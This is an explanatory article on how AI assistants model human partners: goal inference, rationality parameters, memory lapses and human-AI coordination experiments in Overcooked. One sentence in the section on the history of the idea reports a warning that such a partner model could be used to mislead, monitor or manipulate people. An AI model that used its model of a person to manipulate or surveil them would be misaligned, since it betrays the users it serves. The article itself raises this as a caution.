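# Interpretable models of human planning for AI assistants

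## What a model of a human partner is

A partner model is an assistant's model of the person it works with. The assistant uses it to predict the person's actions or infer their goal, and then chooses how to help. The assistant might be a household robot, a program that manages a calendar or a teammate in a video game. Some researchers build partner models by training a neural network on records of human behaviour. Others write an explicit model of how people decide, with a few numbers that represent things such as how far ahead the person plans or how quickly they forget.

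A person seems to have mislaid their phone. They check the coat by the door, lift the sofa cushions, then go to the bathroom. A household assistant saw them take a call in the kitchen an hour ago, but did not see where the phone went. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, use a search like this to argue that behaviour that looks irrational can be sensible given a faulty memory. But forgetting is only one possible explanation. The person may be looking for their keys instead, or they may remember the call and be trying the nearest places without having thought about where to look.

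If the person wants their keys, any remark about the phone is an interruption. If they have forgotten the call, a short reminder may be all they need. If they remember the call but have not thought ahead, a reminder would help little, and a suggestion to start in the kitchen would be more useful.

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) had one adult put a toy in one of two boxes and a second adult move it to the other. The first adult either watched the move or was out of the room. He then tugged at the box he had used, which was now empty and locked. When he had watched the move, 84% of the 18-month-olds went to the box he was tugging. When he had missed it, 72% went to the other box, where the toy was. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of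 mind*, also found that young children helped find the toy more often when the adult had missed the move, but they dispute that the children were attributing a false belief to him. Under either interpretation, the adult's tug looked the same in both conditions, but the useful response depended on whether he had seen the move.

### The vocabulary, applied to the phone

Researchers usually treat a situation like this as a series of decisions. The *state* is everything about the world that matters at a given moment, including where the person and the phone are. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, like lifting a cushion, and it may change the state.

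A *goal* is a state the person wants to bring about, here having the phone in hand. A *reward function* represents what an agent wants by giving states or actions numerical scores. It can encode a simple goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) does this for figures in mazes by subtracting a small amount from the score for every move until they reach their goal, so a short route scores better than a long one. A reward function can also combine several wishes, such as finding the phone quickly and not waking a sleeping child.

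A *plan* is a course of action for reaching the goal, such as "coat, then sofa, then bathroom". A *policy* is more general. It is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, including situations the person did not expect.

The person has to search because they cannot see the whole state. They have a *belief*, which in this literature means a set of probabilities over the possible states. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that the phone is in the coat, 30% that it is in the sofa and 10% that it is in the kitchen. They search the coat thoroughly and find nothing. The probabilities are now 75% for the sofa and 25% for the kitchen, so it is sensible to look in the sofa next. The assistant, which saw the call, would have started in the kitchen. The person is acting sensibly on a poor belief, but someone who could see only their route might well mistake this for carelessness.

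Part of the assistant's own belief is about the person. The assistant is uncertain about what they want, what they remember and how carefully they plan. Everything in a partner model is there to reduce that uncertainty.

Real goals fit this scheme less neatly than goals in mazes do. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) defines goals as mental representations of desired future states, and stresses that people often leave them unspoken, revise them and nest them inside larger ones. Our searcher may want the phone only to call a taxi. An assistant that knew this could order the taxi and leave the phone for later. But an assistant whose partner model contains only two candidate goals, phone and keys, cannot infer that the searcher wants a taxi, however carefully it watches.

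### Bayes' rule

Planning runs from a goal to actions. *Inverse planning* runs the other way, and infers a person's goal by asking which goal would make their observed actions most likely. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which Baker and colleagues apply in this form:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula multiplies how probable a goal was before watching the person act (the *prior*) by how probable their actions would be if they had that goal (the *likelihood*). Repeating this for every candidate goal and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the probability of each goal after watching the person (the *posterior*).

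Suppose that before the search starts, the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the person wants their phone and a 30% chance that they want their keys. The person then goes to the coat. Suppose also that someone looking for their keys would start there 60% of the time, while someone looking for their phone, who remembered the call in the kitchen, would start there only 10% of the time. Multiplying each initial probability by the chance of starting at the coat gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the phone and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the keys. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give the keys a probability of 72%, up from 30%.

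Suppose the person has forgotten the call, and that a forgetful phone-seeker would start with the coat 40% of the time. The product for the phone rises to 0.28, making the phone the more likely goal at 61%. The prior and the action are the same as before, so the assistant's conclusion about the person's goal changed only because of its assumption about their memory. An assistant that assumes a perfect memory will treat lapses as evidence of a different goal, which is the main reason researchers try to infer goals and limitations together.

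Baker and colleagues calculate the likelihood of a person's actions given each goal by working out what someone with that goal ought to do and then allowing for some error. They use a Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more probable.

### Predicting, inferring and explaining

A partner model can serve up to three purposes, and a model that serves one well may not serve the others at all.

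A model of a human partner can predict the person's next action. One way is to work out what the person would do next under each candidate goal, and weight each answer by that goal's posterior probability. In the earlier example, the probability was 72% that the person was looking for keys and 28% that they were looking for a phone. If a key-seeker would try the bowl in the hall next with probability 50%, and a phone-seeker with probability 5%, the assistant should expect a visit to the bowl with probability 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.05, or about 37%. A model can also ignore goals and learn from records which actions tend to follow which. That may be enough for a robot that only needs to keep out of the person's way.

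A model of a human partner can infer the person's goal. An assistant needs to know the goal when it acts on the person's behalf, because the person's next action may be a mistake. Even if a robot can predict perfectly that someone is about to search the bathroom, that prediction alone is no reason for the robot to search there too.

A model of a human partner can also explain why the person falls short of the goal. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that assistants must be able to spot gaps in a partner's knowledge and tell mistakes from intentional deviations. Athul Paul Jacob, a computer scientist who studies how long people plan before they act, says in MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* that an assistant could use someone's past behavior to step in when they are about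 to make a mistake, or to adapt to their weaknesses.

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) also make a more theoretical argument for explanation in *Planning with Theory of Mind*. They point out that people use their understanding of other minds to plan how to change what others think and do, as well as to predict it, and argue that this kind of planning requires a structured representation of causes. The phone case supports this. The assistant might be able to predict from records of past searches that the person will look in the bathroom next. But to choose between a reminder and a suggested route, it has to estimate what the person would do after each, and the records may contain no searches in which anyone offered either. A model in which memory affects belief and belief affects action can at least produce an estimate, but its accuracy depends on whether the model has the causes right.

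### What makes a parameter interpretable

An *interpretable parameter* is a quantity in a partner model that stands for something nameable about the person. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, set the demanding standard that the parameter should isolate a specific and unique element of cognition. The forgetting rate θ in Zhu and colleagues' simulations is a clear example because it is the chance, at each step, that a stored sighting of the target drops out of memory. Other models have a parameter for the inference budget, which is how much computation a person uses to make a decision.

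A parameter like θ is useful to an assistant because it bears directly on which help to give. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated assistant that could stay silent, give a memory hint or, for a larger penalty, recommend an action. It rarely intervened with simulated users whose θ was 0.3 or lower, gave more of both kinds of help in the middle of the range, and relied more on direct advice from 0.9 upwards, where a user would probably forget a reminder at once. A designer can judge whether that policy makes sense, and a user could, in principle, look at their own θ and object.

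By contrast, some networks only predict actions. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what a participant will choose next. It has about 70 billion weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and nobody assigned any of them to represent memory or planning. If Centaur predicts that a participant will repeat an earlier mistake, it outputs only the choice, not a separate estimate of how much the participant has forgotten.

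*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment on Centaur, argues that predicting behaviour does not amount to explaining it. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller networks on the same data, and they accept that their own models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". Their eight main networks performed almost identically on new participants in familiar experiments, but the gap between the best and the worst grew almost ninefold on experiments unlike those in the training data. This should worry anyone designing an assistant, since a home or an office will keep producing situations that no training set contained.

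The networks do have the advantage of accuracy. Centaur predicted choices better than models that psychologists had built by hand for particular tasks. Oh and Gobet suggest using such networks to measure how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. They cite a network, trained on 82.8 million moves in a four-in-a-row game, that exposed systematic failures in an explicit model of how people search for a move. A model can have clearly named parameters and still be wrong about how people decide, a problem known as misspecification.

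A parameter's name also doesn't guarantee that it measures the same thing in every task. Eckstein and colleagues gave 291 people three learning tasks and fitted a model to each. The learning rate for good outcomes, which is how strongly a person revises their expectations after a success, averaged 0.77 in one task and 0.07 in another for the same people. So "interpretable" is best read as a claim about what a parameter is *meant* to measure, which researchers then have to check.

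### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source of these models is plan recognition, a branch of AI. Schank and Abelson in 1977, and Kautz and Allen in 1986, represented behaviour in logical form, with scripts and hierarchies of events, and asked which goals the observed actions were necessary or sufficient for. Charniak and Goldman added probabilities in 1991, but their method required knowing in advance how likely each action was under each goal. Baker and colleagues, working in cognitive science, derived those likelihoods by assuming that people plan more or less rationally. In their experiment, sixteen volunteers watched figures move through mazes and rated where each was heading, and the best inverse planning model correlated with their ratings at 0.97. A crude rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96, so most of the mazes did not really separate the model from the rule. The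 difference came mainly from a few cases where the earlier part of the path mattered.

Those figures always knew where everything in the maze was, so they can't represent someone who forgets a phone. Research on bounded rationality provides the tools to model such lapses. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, recount the economist Herbert Simon's argument that limits on computation, time and knowledge lead people to settle for the first option that is good enough. Later work on computational rationality studies which decision is best after accounting for the computation needed to reach it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, joined the two traditions. They modelled a person as a planner who searches a little, acts and then plans again, which let them infer goals even from attempts that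 failed or doubled back.

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, turned this line of research into a proposal for AI design. They argue that a good partner understands our goals, plans, beliefs (including false ones) and limits on time and memory. It should also adjust to whether it is dealing with an expert, a layperson or a child. They want engineers to build this understanding in explicitly, because they expect it to be brittle if it emerges from training on human text. One of their examples, WatChat, answers a programmer's question about surprising output by first inferring which misconception would have led the programmer to expect something else. The work is a position paper supported by case studies, and it does not test whether explicit models are better than the alternative in general. They also warn that a model good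 enough to help someone is good enough to mislead, monitor or manipulate them.

According to *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), many current agents still respond to instructions without actively inferring what their partner intends as the work goes on. Mirsky and colleagues observe that an agent built on a language model may give a plausible account of a person's intentions but then fail to keep to it, or to revise it when new evidence arrives. They propose that the language model suggest interpretations, such as "they have forgotten the call", while an explicit partner model records the evidence for each one and how uncertain it is. They want researchers to judge these combined systems by whether they improve anticipation, clarification and recovery from misunderstandings over time and with different partners.

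## How much a partner model improves teamwork

Building a partner model takes effort, and an assistant might do just as well without one. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model of human behaviour helps an assistant in a cooking game. They expected such a model to matter more in cooperation than in competition, and explained why with two small game trees.

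### Why mistakes cost more when the score is shared

In both trees the AI goes left or right, and then the person goes left or right. In the first tree they are opponents, so the person wants the AI's score to be as low as possible. If the person makes the best reply, the AI gets 3 points by going right and less by going left, so it goes right. The person then makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7.

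In the second tree, the AI and the person share a single score, and both try to maximize it. The best result, 8, is on the left. The AI goes left because it assumes that the person will choose correctly. The person makes a mistake, and they both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

Write R(a, h) for the AI's score when it takes action a and the person replies with h. Against an opponent, the AI can choose its action by

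max over a of [min over h of R(a, h)]

The minimum is a floor. A person who replies badly can only push the score above it, so an AI that wrongly assumes perfect play never gets less than it planned for. It may miss a chance to win by more, but that is all it loses. With a partner, the same assumption of perfect play gives

max over a of [max over h of R(a, h)]

The inner maximum is a ceiling. Every mistake by the person pushes the score below it, and nothing in the formula limits how far.

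A partner model replaces the assumption of perfect play with a probability p that the person finds the right reply. Going left in the shared game is then worth 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p, points on average. Suppose, for illustration, that going right earns 5 points whatever the person does. Left is the better choice only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. An AI that assumes perfect play goes left every time, even with a careless partner. An inaccurate partner model can cause the same mistake. If the AI estimates p at 90% when it is really 30%, it goes left expecting 7.3 points but gets 3.1 on average.

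Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why *self-play*, which trains an agent with copies of itself as partners or opponents, has worked so well in competitive games like Go. The agent never plays with humans during training, but unexpected human moves mostly help it in a competitive game, whereas they hurt it in a cooperative one. In cooperative games, the copies can also develop conventions that a new partner wouldn't know. For example, agents trained by self-play in the cooperative card game Hanabi used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would have understood immediately.

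### The Overcooked experiment

Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in which two cooks move around a grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out.

Even these rules leave room for misunderstanding. Suppose one soup is ready to serve and another pot still needs an onion. The person is better placed to add the onion, and the AI to serve the soup, but the person heads for a dish. An AI that assumes the person plays perfectly will expect them to turn back for the onion and will keep heading for a dish itself, so both end up fetching dishes and neither adds the onion.

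The researchers designed five kitchens, or layouts, to cause different kinds of trouble:

- **Cramped Room** is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook a separate area that suits different jobs.
- **Coordination Ring** is a loop, where the cooks block each other unless they agree on a direction.
- **Forced Coordination** separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
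- **Counter Circuit** rewards cooks who pass onions across a central counter, which people don't always think of.

To give an agent some experience of human play, the researchers recorded pairs of people in each kitchen and kept about 16 games per layout. They used *behaviour cloning*, training a network to copy the recorded human actions. The network received a description of the situation, such as where the nearest onion was, and learned to output a probability for each action. Like Centaur, the clone had no interpretable parameters. It was also rather crude and sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that made it move at random after three steps in the same place.

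The researchers made two clones for each kitchen from separate halves of the recordings. One served as a practice partner, and the other stood in for a human in simulated tests. The human-aware agent learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens actions leading to reward. In most kitchens it practised with itself first and moved gradually to the clone. When it started with the clone, it tended to let the clone do all the cooking.

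The two main alternatives were an agent trained by self-play and one trained by population-based training. In the latter, several agents (here, three) practise with one another, and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

Both rivals scored very well with agents of their own kind but much worse with the simulated human, with whom the human-aware agent did far better. The researchers also tested agents that planned their moves by explicit search, in the two kitchens where this was computationally feasible. A planner did well when its partner model was an exact copy of the simulated human. When it instead used the other clone, which was built from the same kind of recordings, it got stuck in loops and scored poorly. Such loops were more likely because the researchers had made the clones always take their most probable action, to keep the search manageable. Still, the planner did badly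 with a partner model that was only slightly wrong.

They then recruited 60 people online and gave each of them one type of agent as a partner in all five kitchens. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and a value this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the type of agent made no difference. The human-aware agent scored highest in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two.

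These figures exclude 41 games that were broken off or in which people seemed to be testing the AI instead of cooking. When the researchers included those games, the human-aware agent still beat the population-trained one, but its lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06).

The gain also depended on the quality of the partner model. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones played much worse than the people they copied. Carroll and colleagues think this gave the human-aware agent the wrong expectations of its human partners, so it lost its advantage. They also suspect the self-play agents did better with real people than in simulation because people, unlike clones, learned to work around them.

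The researchers noticed that the human-aware agent was more flexible where it did well. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one, but the human-aware agent used both. In Coordination Ring, the other agents usually kept moving in one direction and colliding with the person until the person gave way.

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for this flexibility. The clone behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that practised with it encountered a wider range of situations. That variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to a human, may have made the agent more flexible. They thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also have made agents more robust, yet it failed in the same way. So did the planners, which can cope with unfamiliar situations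 by design. But they accepted that practice over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed testing this by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens.

### Variety without human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first tried making the partners more varied. They suspected that the three-member population of 2019 had been too small to stay varied. In the first stage of their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point so that they could develop different habits. They saved each agent at the beginning of training, halfway to its final score and at the end, which gave them beginners, average players and experts. In the second stage, they trained a new agent to play well with all these partners, which were frozen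 so that the new agent had to adjust to them.

The AI did much better when it had practised with beginners as well as experts. Paired with a simulated human, it delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for a version that had practised only with experts. With partners that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

In games with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which trained with a varied collection of artificial partners, delivered more soups than an agent trained with a clone of human play, and people preferred it. The human model still helped, since the clone-trained agent again beat plain self-play, as it had in 2019. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of a human model, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout to build their clones, but needing recordings is one of the drawbacks of the approach. *Shaping Zero-Shot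 Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports, from games with 40 people, that practice with varied and imperfect artificial partners prepares an agent for human ones.

Strouse and colleagues noticed that people in the game often stood still. A self-play expert rarely encounters a partner that does this, but an agent trained with artificial beginners encounters it often. This fits the rival explanation well, because the artificial beginners got the agent used to a partner who wasn't doing much, even though they were not models of human beginners.

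Different partners have different habits, and they also lead the agent into different situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate these two kinds of variety in *OvercookedV2*. They studied *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a partner never met in training. An easy way to measure it is *cross-play*, where researchers pair agents that they trained separately. In Counter Circuit, standard self-play agents scored 163 when paired with themselves and only 59 when paired with one another.

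Gessler and colleagues then collected situations that came up when separately trained agents played together, and used them as starting points for practice. Each agent still practised only with itself. The cross-play score in Counter Circuit rose from 59 to 140. In Forced Coordination, the gap between an agent's score with itself and its score with others fell from 61 points to 8. The agents coped better with unfamiliar situations, although they had learned nothing about how to read a partner. In Coordination Ring, the gap fell only from 118 to 71, so part of it must have had another cause. These tests involved only AI agents, not human players. Still, they suggest that much of what looks like poor teamwork in Overcooked results from poor preparation, which makes the game a weak test of partner models.

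Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran something close to the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They wrote a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained an agent by self-play across them, excluding the five standard layouts. Although the agent's only partner was itself, it could not rely on a habit such as "go to the third square from the left", because the next kitchen would be different. It had to learn more general ways to get onions into pots without blocking the other cook.

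The researchers tested this agent with 80 people, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The agent had not trained in those kitchens, but it outscored the Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had. Fictitious Co-Play scored zero when the researchers tested the agents on 100 newly generated kitchens without human players.

One rival, E3T, scored higher with people. E3T is a self-play method that adds randomness to the practice partner and trains an extra network to predict what the partner will do. It had practised in the test kitchens, but when Jha and colleagues gave a version of their own agent extra practice in each test kitchen, that version still scored lower than E3T. The likely reasons for E3T's lead are therefore the partner's randomness, the prediction or some mixture of the two.

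People preferred the agents that had learned across many kitchens, even though those agents scored lower. They found these agents more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues think the agents' helpfulness may have lowered their score, because an agent that goes along with a person's poor strategy will make fewer soups. The higher score isn't obviously the better result for an assistant.

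Jha and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners by training E3T across generated kitchens. The combined agent averaged 28 points in cross-play on the standard layouts, compared with 131 for their original agent. They suspected that the combined agent needed a larger network and longer training.

### Learning to predict the partner

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, got the combination to work. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, again has two stages. First, they train a group of partners by self-play across generated kitchens, saving a copy of each partner early, midway and late in training. Then they freeze the partners and train a new agent with them in kitchens that keep changing.

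The new agent also has to predict what will happen next. A network with a memory reads everything that the agent has seen in the game so far and compresses it into a list of numbers, z. One part of the agent uses z to choose an action. Another part uses z and the chosen action to predict the next state of the kitchen. The penalty for a poor prediction is

−log P(next state | z, own action)

The penalty is about 0.1 if the agent gave a probability of 90% to what happened, and 2.3 if it gave 10%. Training optimizes for a high game score and a low penalty at the same time.

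The next state depends on the partner's move as well as the agent's own. If the partner is holding an onion at a pot, the agent can only predict how many onions will be in the pot by predicting whether the partner will drop theirs in. So the penalty pushes the network to store information about the partner in z, without specifying which information.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each of them to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played one game with each of six agents, in random order. The five rivals were:

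- Fictitious Co-Play
- the many-kitchens agent of Jha and colleagues
- MEP, which rewards variety within the group of practice partners
- CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which trains partners to have different conventions
- PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner

The new agent scored significantly higher than all five. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

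When the researchers removed the prediction task, cross-play scores dropped clearly. This is the most direct evidence here that predicting a partner helps, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But the researchers compared the two versions only with AI partners, so the prediction task's contribution to the human results is an inference. The task covers the kitchen as well as the partner, and Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand how it helps.

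One test for signs of a partner model inside the agent used a simple classifier, trained to predict from z whether the agent's current partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. Its predictions were better than chance and improved as the game went on. The same test showed no such pattern in Jha and colleagues' agent, which had only practised with itself.

The agent's behaviour also changed with its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion next to the right-hand pot, which has one onion in it, while the top pot has two. With a well-trained partner, it usually drops the onion in the right-hand pot, which is quicker, and leaves its partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to turn to the top pot and complete that soup itself. As in the shared game tree, the agent is choosing whether to rely on its partner's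 competence.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the same classifier to games with people. On average, the people it placed in the late-stage group reported the most experience with Overcooked, but its groupings matched people's own reports only loosely. This is partly to be expected, because experience with the video game only roughly predicts how well someone will play a simplified version. A more basic problem is that the categories describe stages in the training of an artificial agent, and an early-stage agent may not hesitate, misread the controls or have an odd plan as a human beginner might.

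This measure of skill is much less interpretable than a parameter such as a rate of forgetting. An assistant might learn from it that a person is struggling, but not why. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, but less accurately in games with lower scores. That would be a drawback in an assistant, since the people who are doing badly probably need the most help.

### What the kitchen leaves out

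In Overcooked, an agent can play well with strangers without any model built from human data. Prediction still seems to help, and an agent under pressure to predict can form a rough partner model of its own. A good human model could still add something, since Zhang and colleagues did not compare their agent with one trained with a human clone. None of these human studies included an agent that estimated a person's planning depth or memory, so they don't show whether such structured models beat learned ones.

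The standard game is also a weak test of a partner model, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen and neither knows anything that the other doesn't. Gessler and colleagues therefore built a harder version, OvercookedV2, in which a cook may have to work out the recipe from what their partner does. In two of its kitchens, no fixed strategy is enough, and the cooks have to settle on a convention as they play. Agents that had practised from varied starting points did not solve these kitchens, averaging −55 and −12 in cross-play.

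Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, have since made rapid progress on them. They asked language models to write a cook's policy as a computer program, test it by self-play and revise it. In the same two kitchens, programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged scores of 172 and 218 when paired with programs from separate runs. The researchers suggested no strategies for this game, but some of the programs model how a partner will respond, and others form conventions during play. This brings back explicit reasoning about a partner, in code that a person can read. However, the partners in this test were other programs by the same model, so it did not measure how well the programs would model a human cook.

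All of these agents are also given the team's goal, which the game's scoring rules define. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when a person wants something else. In one of its kitchens, the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every practice partner in a Fictitious Co-Play group learned to make only onion soup, since that scores best. The agent trained with them was then paired with a partner who wanted to make tomato soup. It kept adding onions, which produced mixed soups that were worth nothing.

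The earlier practice partners all wanted the same thing, so adding more of them would not have fixed this problem. Yu and colleagues gave each partner its own hidden reward function, which adds up the events in a game, each with its own weight. For example, one partner might gain from picking up tomatoes, while another might lose from picking up onions. An agent that practised with these partners scored higher with real people than the earlier methods did, and people rated it the most helpful. Each weight represents how much a cook likes or dislikes a particular event, which makes the reward function easy to interpret. But the researchers had to choose the events in advance, so the agent never practised with a partner that cared about anything else.

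## Inferring a goal from actions

In most of these kitchens, both cooks want what the scoring rules reward, and the agent is trained on those rules. In a home or an office, an assistant usually has to infer the person's goal by watching them. Inverse planning does this, as in the search for the phone. The assistant lists candidate goals, estimates how likely the person's action would be under each one, and updates the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule. The posterior after one action becomes the prior for the next. The hard part is estimating how likely each action would be, because even people with a clear goal take wrong turns. If the assistant assumed that people always choose perfectly, it would give a wrong turn zero probability under the true goal, so a single mistake would permanently rule that goal out.

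### The Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model avoids this by giving every action some probability, and better actions more. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use it to predict where someone will walk:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a))

The sum runs over every action a that the person could take. Q is the value of an action under the goal, which is its immediate reward plus the most reward the person can get afterwards. For someone walking to a known spot, Q is minus the total of the step's length and the distance left after it. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action.

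Suppose a person stands in a corridor with a kettle at the left end and a printer at the right. Each pace reduces the person's reward by 1 unit. If they want the kettle, stepping left brings them one pace closer and stepping right takes them one pace further away, so stepping left is worth 2 units more than stepping right. If they want the printer, stepping left is worth 2 units less. The assistant initially assigns each goal a probability of 1/2, and then the person steps left.

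With only two actions, the formula depends only on the difference between their values. Someone who wants the kettle steps left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2β)), and someone who wants the printer does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). At β = 1, these probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The priors are equal and cancel out, so the posterior for the kettle after a left step is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. At β = 0.25 the posterior is 0.62, and at β = 3 it is 0.998. The strength of the evidence from one step therefore depends on β, which the assistant cannot observe directly.

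Every further pace to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the kettle by e^(2β), and every pace to the right divides them by the same amount. That factor is about 1.6 at β = 0.25, 7.4 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 3. (Because β multiplies the values, a very reliable person can also look just like one who cares a lot about saving a few paces.)

### Becoming sure too soon

Now suppose the person is pacing about on the phone, so their true β is 0.25, but the assistant assumes 3. After one step to the left, the assistant gives the kettle a probability of 99.8%, when the correct figure is 62%. If it acts on first steps like this, it will fetch the wrong thing 38% of the time, while expecting to be wrong about once in 400. A probability of 99.8% would be justified only once the person had taken twelve more steps to the left than to the right.

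The opposite error is to underestimate β. If the person's β is 3 and the assistant assumes 0.25, the assistant will need those twelve paces to become as sure as it could have been after one. It may well offer help too late to be useful, but it is unlikely to be confidently wrong.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry when inferring which colours simulated people liked from their moves on a grid of coloured squares. They proved that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the corridor, someone who wants the kettle steps the wrong way 38% of the time at β = 0.25 but only 0.25% of the time at β = 3, so under the higher value an ordinary slip counts as strong evidence that they want the printer. When the simulated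 people were very erratic, assuming β = 1 led to much worse inferences than using their true β. Setting β too low did less harm, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on that side.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) examines how a robot's inferences depend on what it assumes the person is able to do. If someone puts a glass on the low shelf because they can't reach the high one, a robot that thinks they could have reached it will conclude that they prefer the low shelf. A more cautious robot, which assumes the low shelf was their only option, will learn nothing from the choice, even if they did prefer it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, overestimating a person's abilities teaches the robot the wrong reward function, and underestimating them teaches it nothing.

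Measuring β is better than guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal, so that mistakes were visible, and chose the β that made their behaviour most likely. In a small study, seven people guided a figure across the grid with deliberately slippery controls, and also compared pairs of ready-made routes. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from the demonstrations, but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Because the same people were less reliable when giving demonstrations than when comparing routes, a β measured in one setting may not suit another. The method also requires people to adopt someone else's goal, which Ghosal and colleagues admit may be difficult outside the laboratory.

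### Lowering confidence when a prediction fails

An assistant can also revise β as it watches, but its estimate depends on which goals its model allows as well as on how rational the person is. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. A model in which she has a single fixed goal can explain this only with a low β, as erratic walking. They built two richer models, one in which she can change her mind about where she is going and one in which she can have an errand on the way, such as posting a letter. Both can explain why she turned round without a low β. In their first maze experiment, the model with changing goals best matched viewers' judgments.

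A low β may therefore mean only that something is missing from the model. Fisac and colleagues use this by treating β as "model confidence", which a robot estimates from moment to moment. In their example, a small drone has to cross a room where someone is walking. The drone stores probabilities for about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule each time the person moves. Older movements gradually count for less, so the drone's confidence in the model can recover.

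The corridor shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the assistant knows that the person wants the kettle, and thinks β is equally likely to be 0.25 or 3. One step the wrong way raises the probability of the lower value from 50% to 99%. If the assistant forgot nothing, it would then take eleven steps the right way to make the two values equally likely again. The assistant therefore loses confidence quickly and regains it slowly, which is desirable for a flying machine that could hit someone.

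The assistant can estimate β and the goal together. Suppose it starts by treating both goals and both values of β as equally likely, and the person steps left, right and left again. With β fixed at 3, it would be 99.8% sure that the goal is the kettle. If it also updates β, the step to the right makes the lower value far more probable, and it is only 63% sure.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared three versions: one with β fixed at 0.05, which always had low confidence in its predictions, one with β fixed at 10, which always had high confidence, and one that estimated β. In one set of walks, people went round a coffee spill that was not on the drone's map. The version that estimated β almost always stayed at a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. In another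 set, people visited two places on the drone's list of goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the list. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. When people walked straight to a listed goal, the three did about equally well. Because the walks were recordings, nobody could step aside for the drone or be startled by it, and the model assumes that people ignore it.

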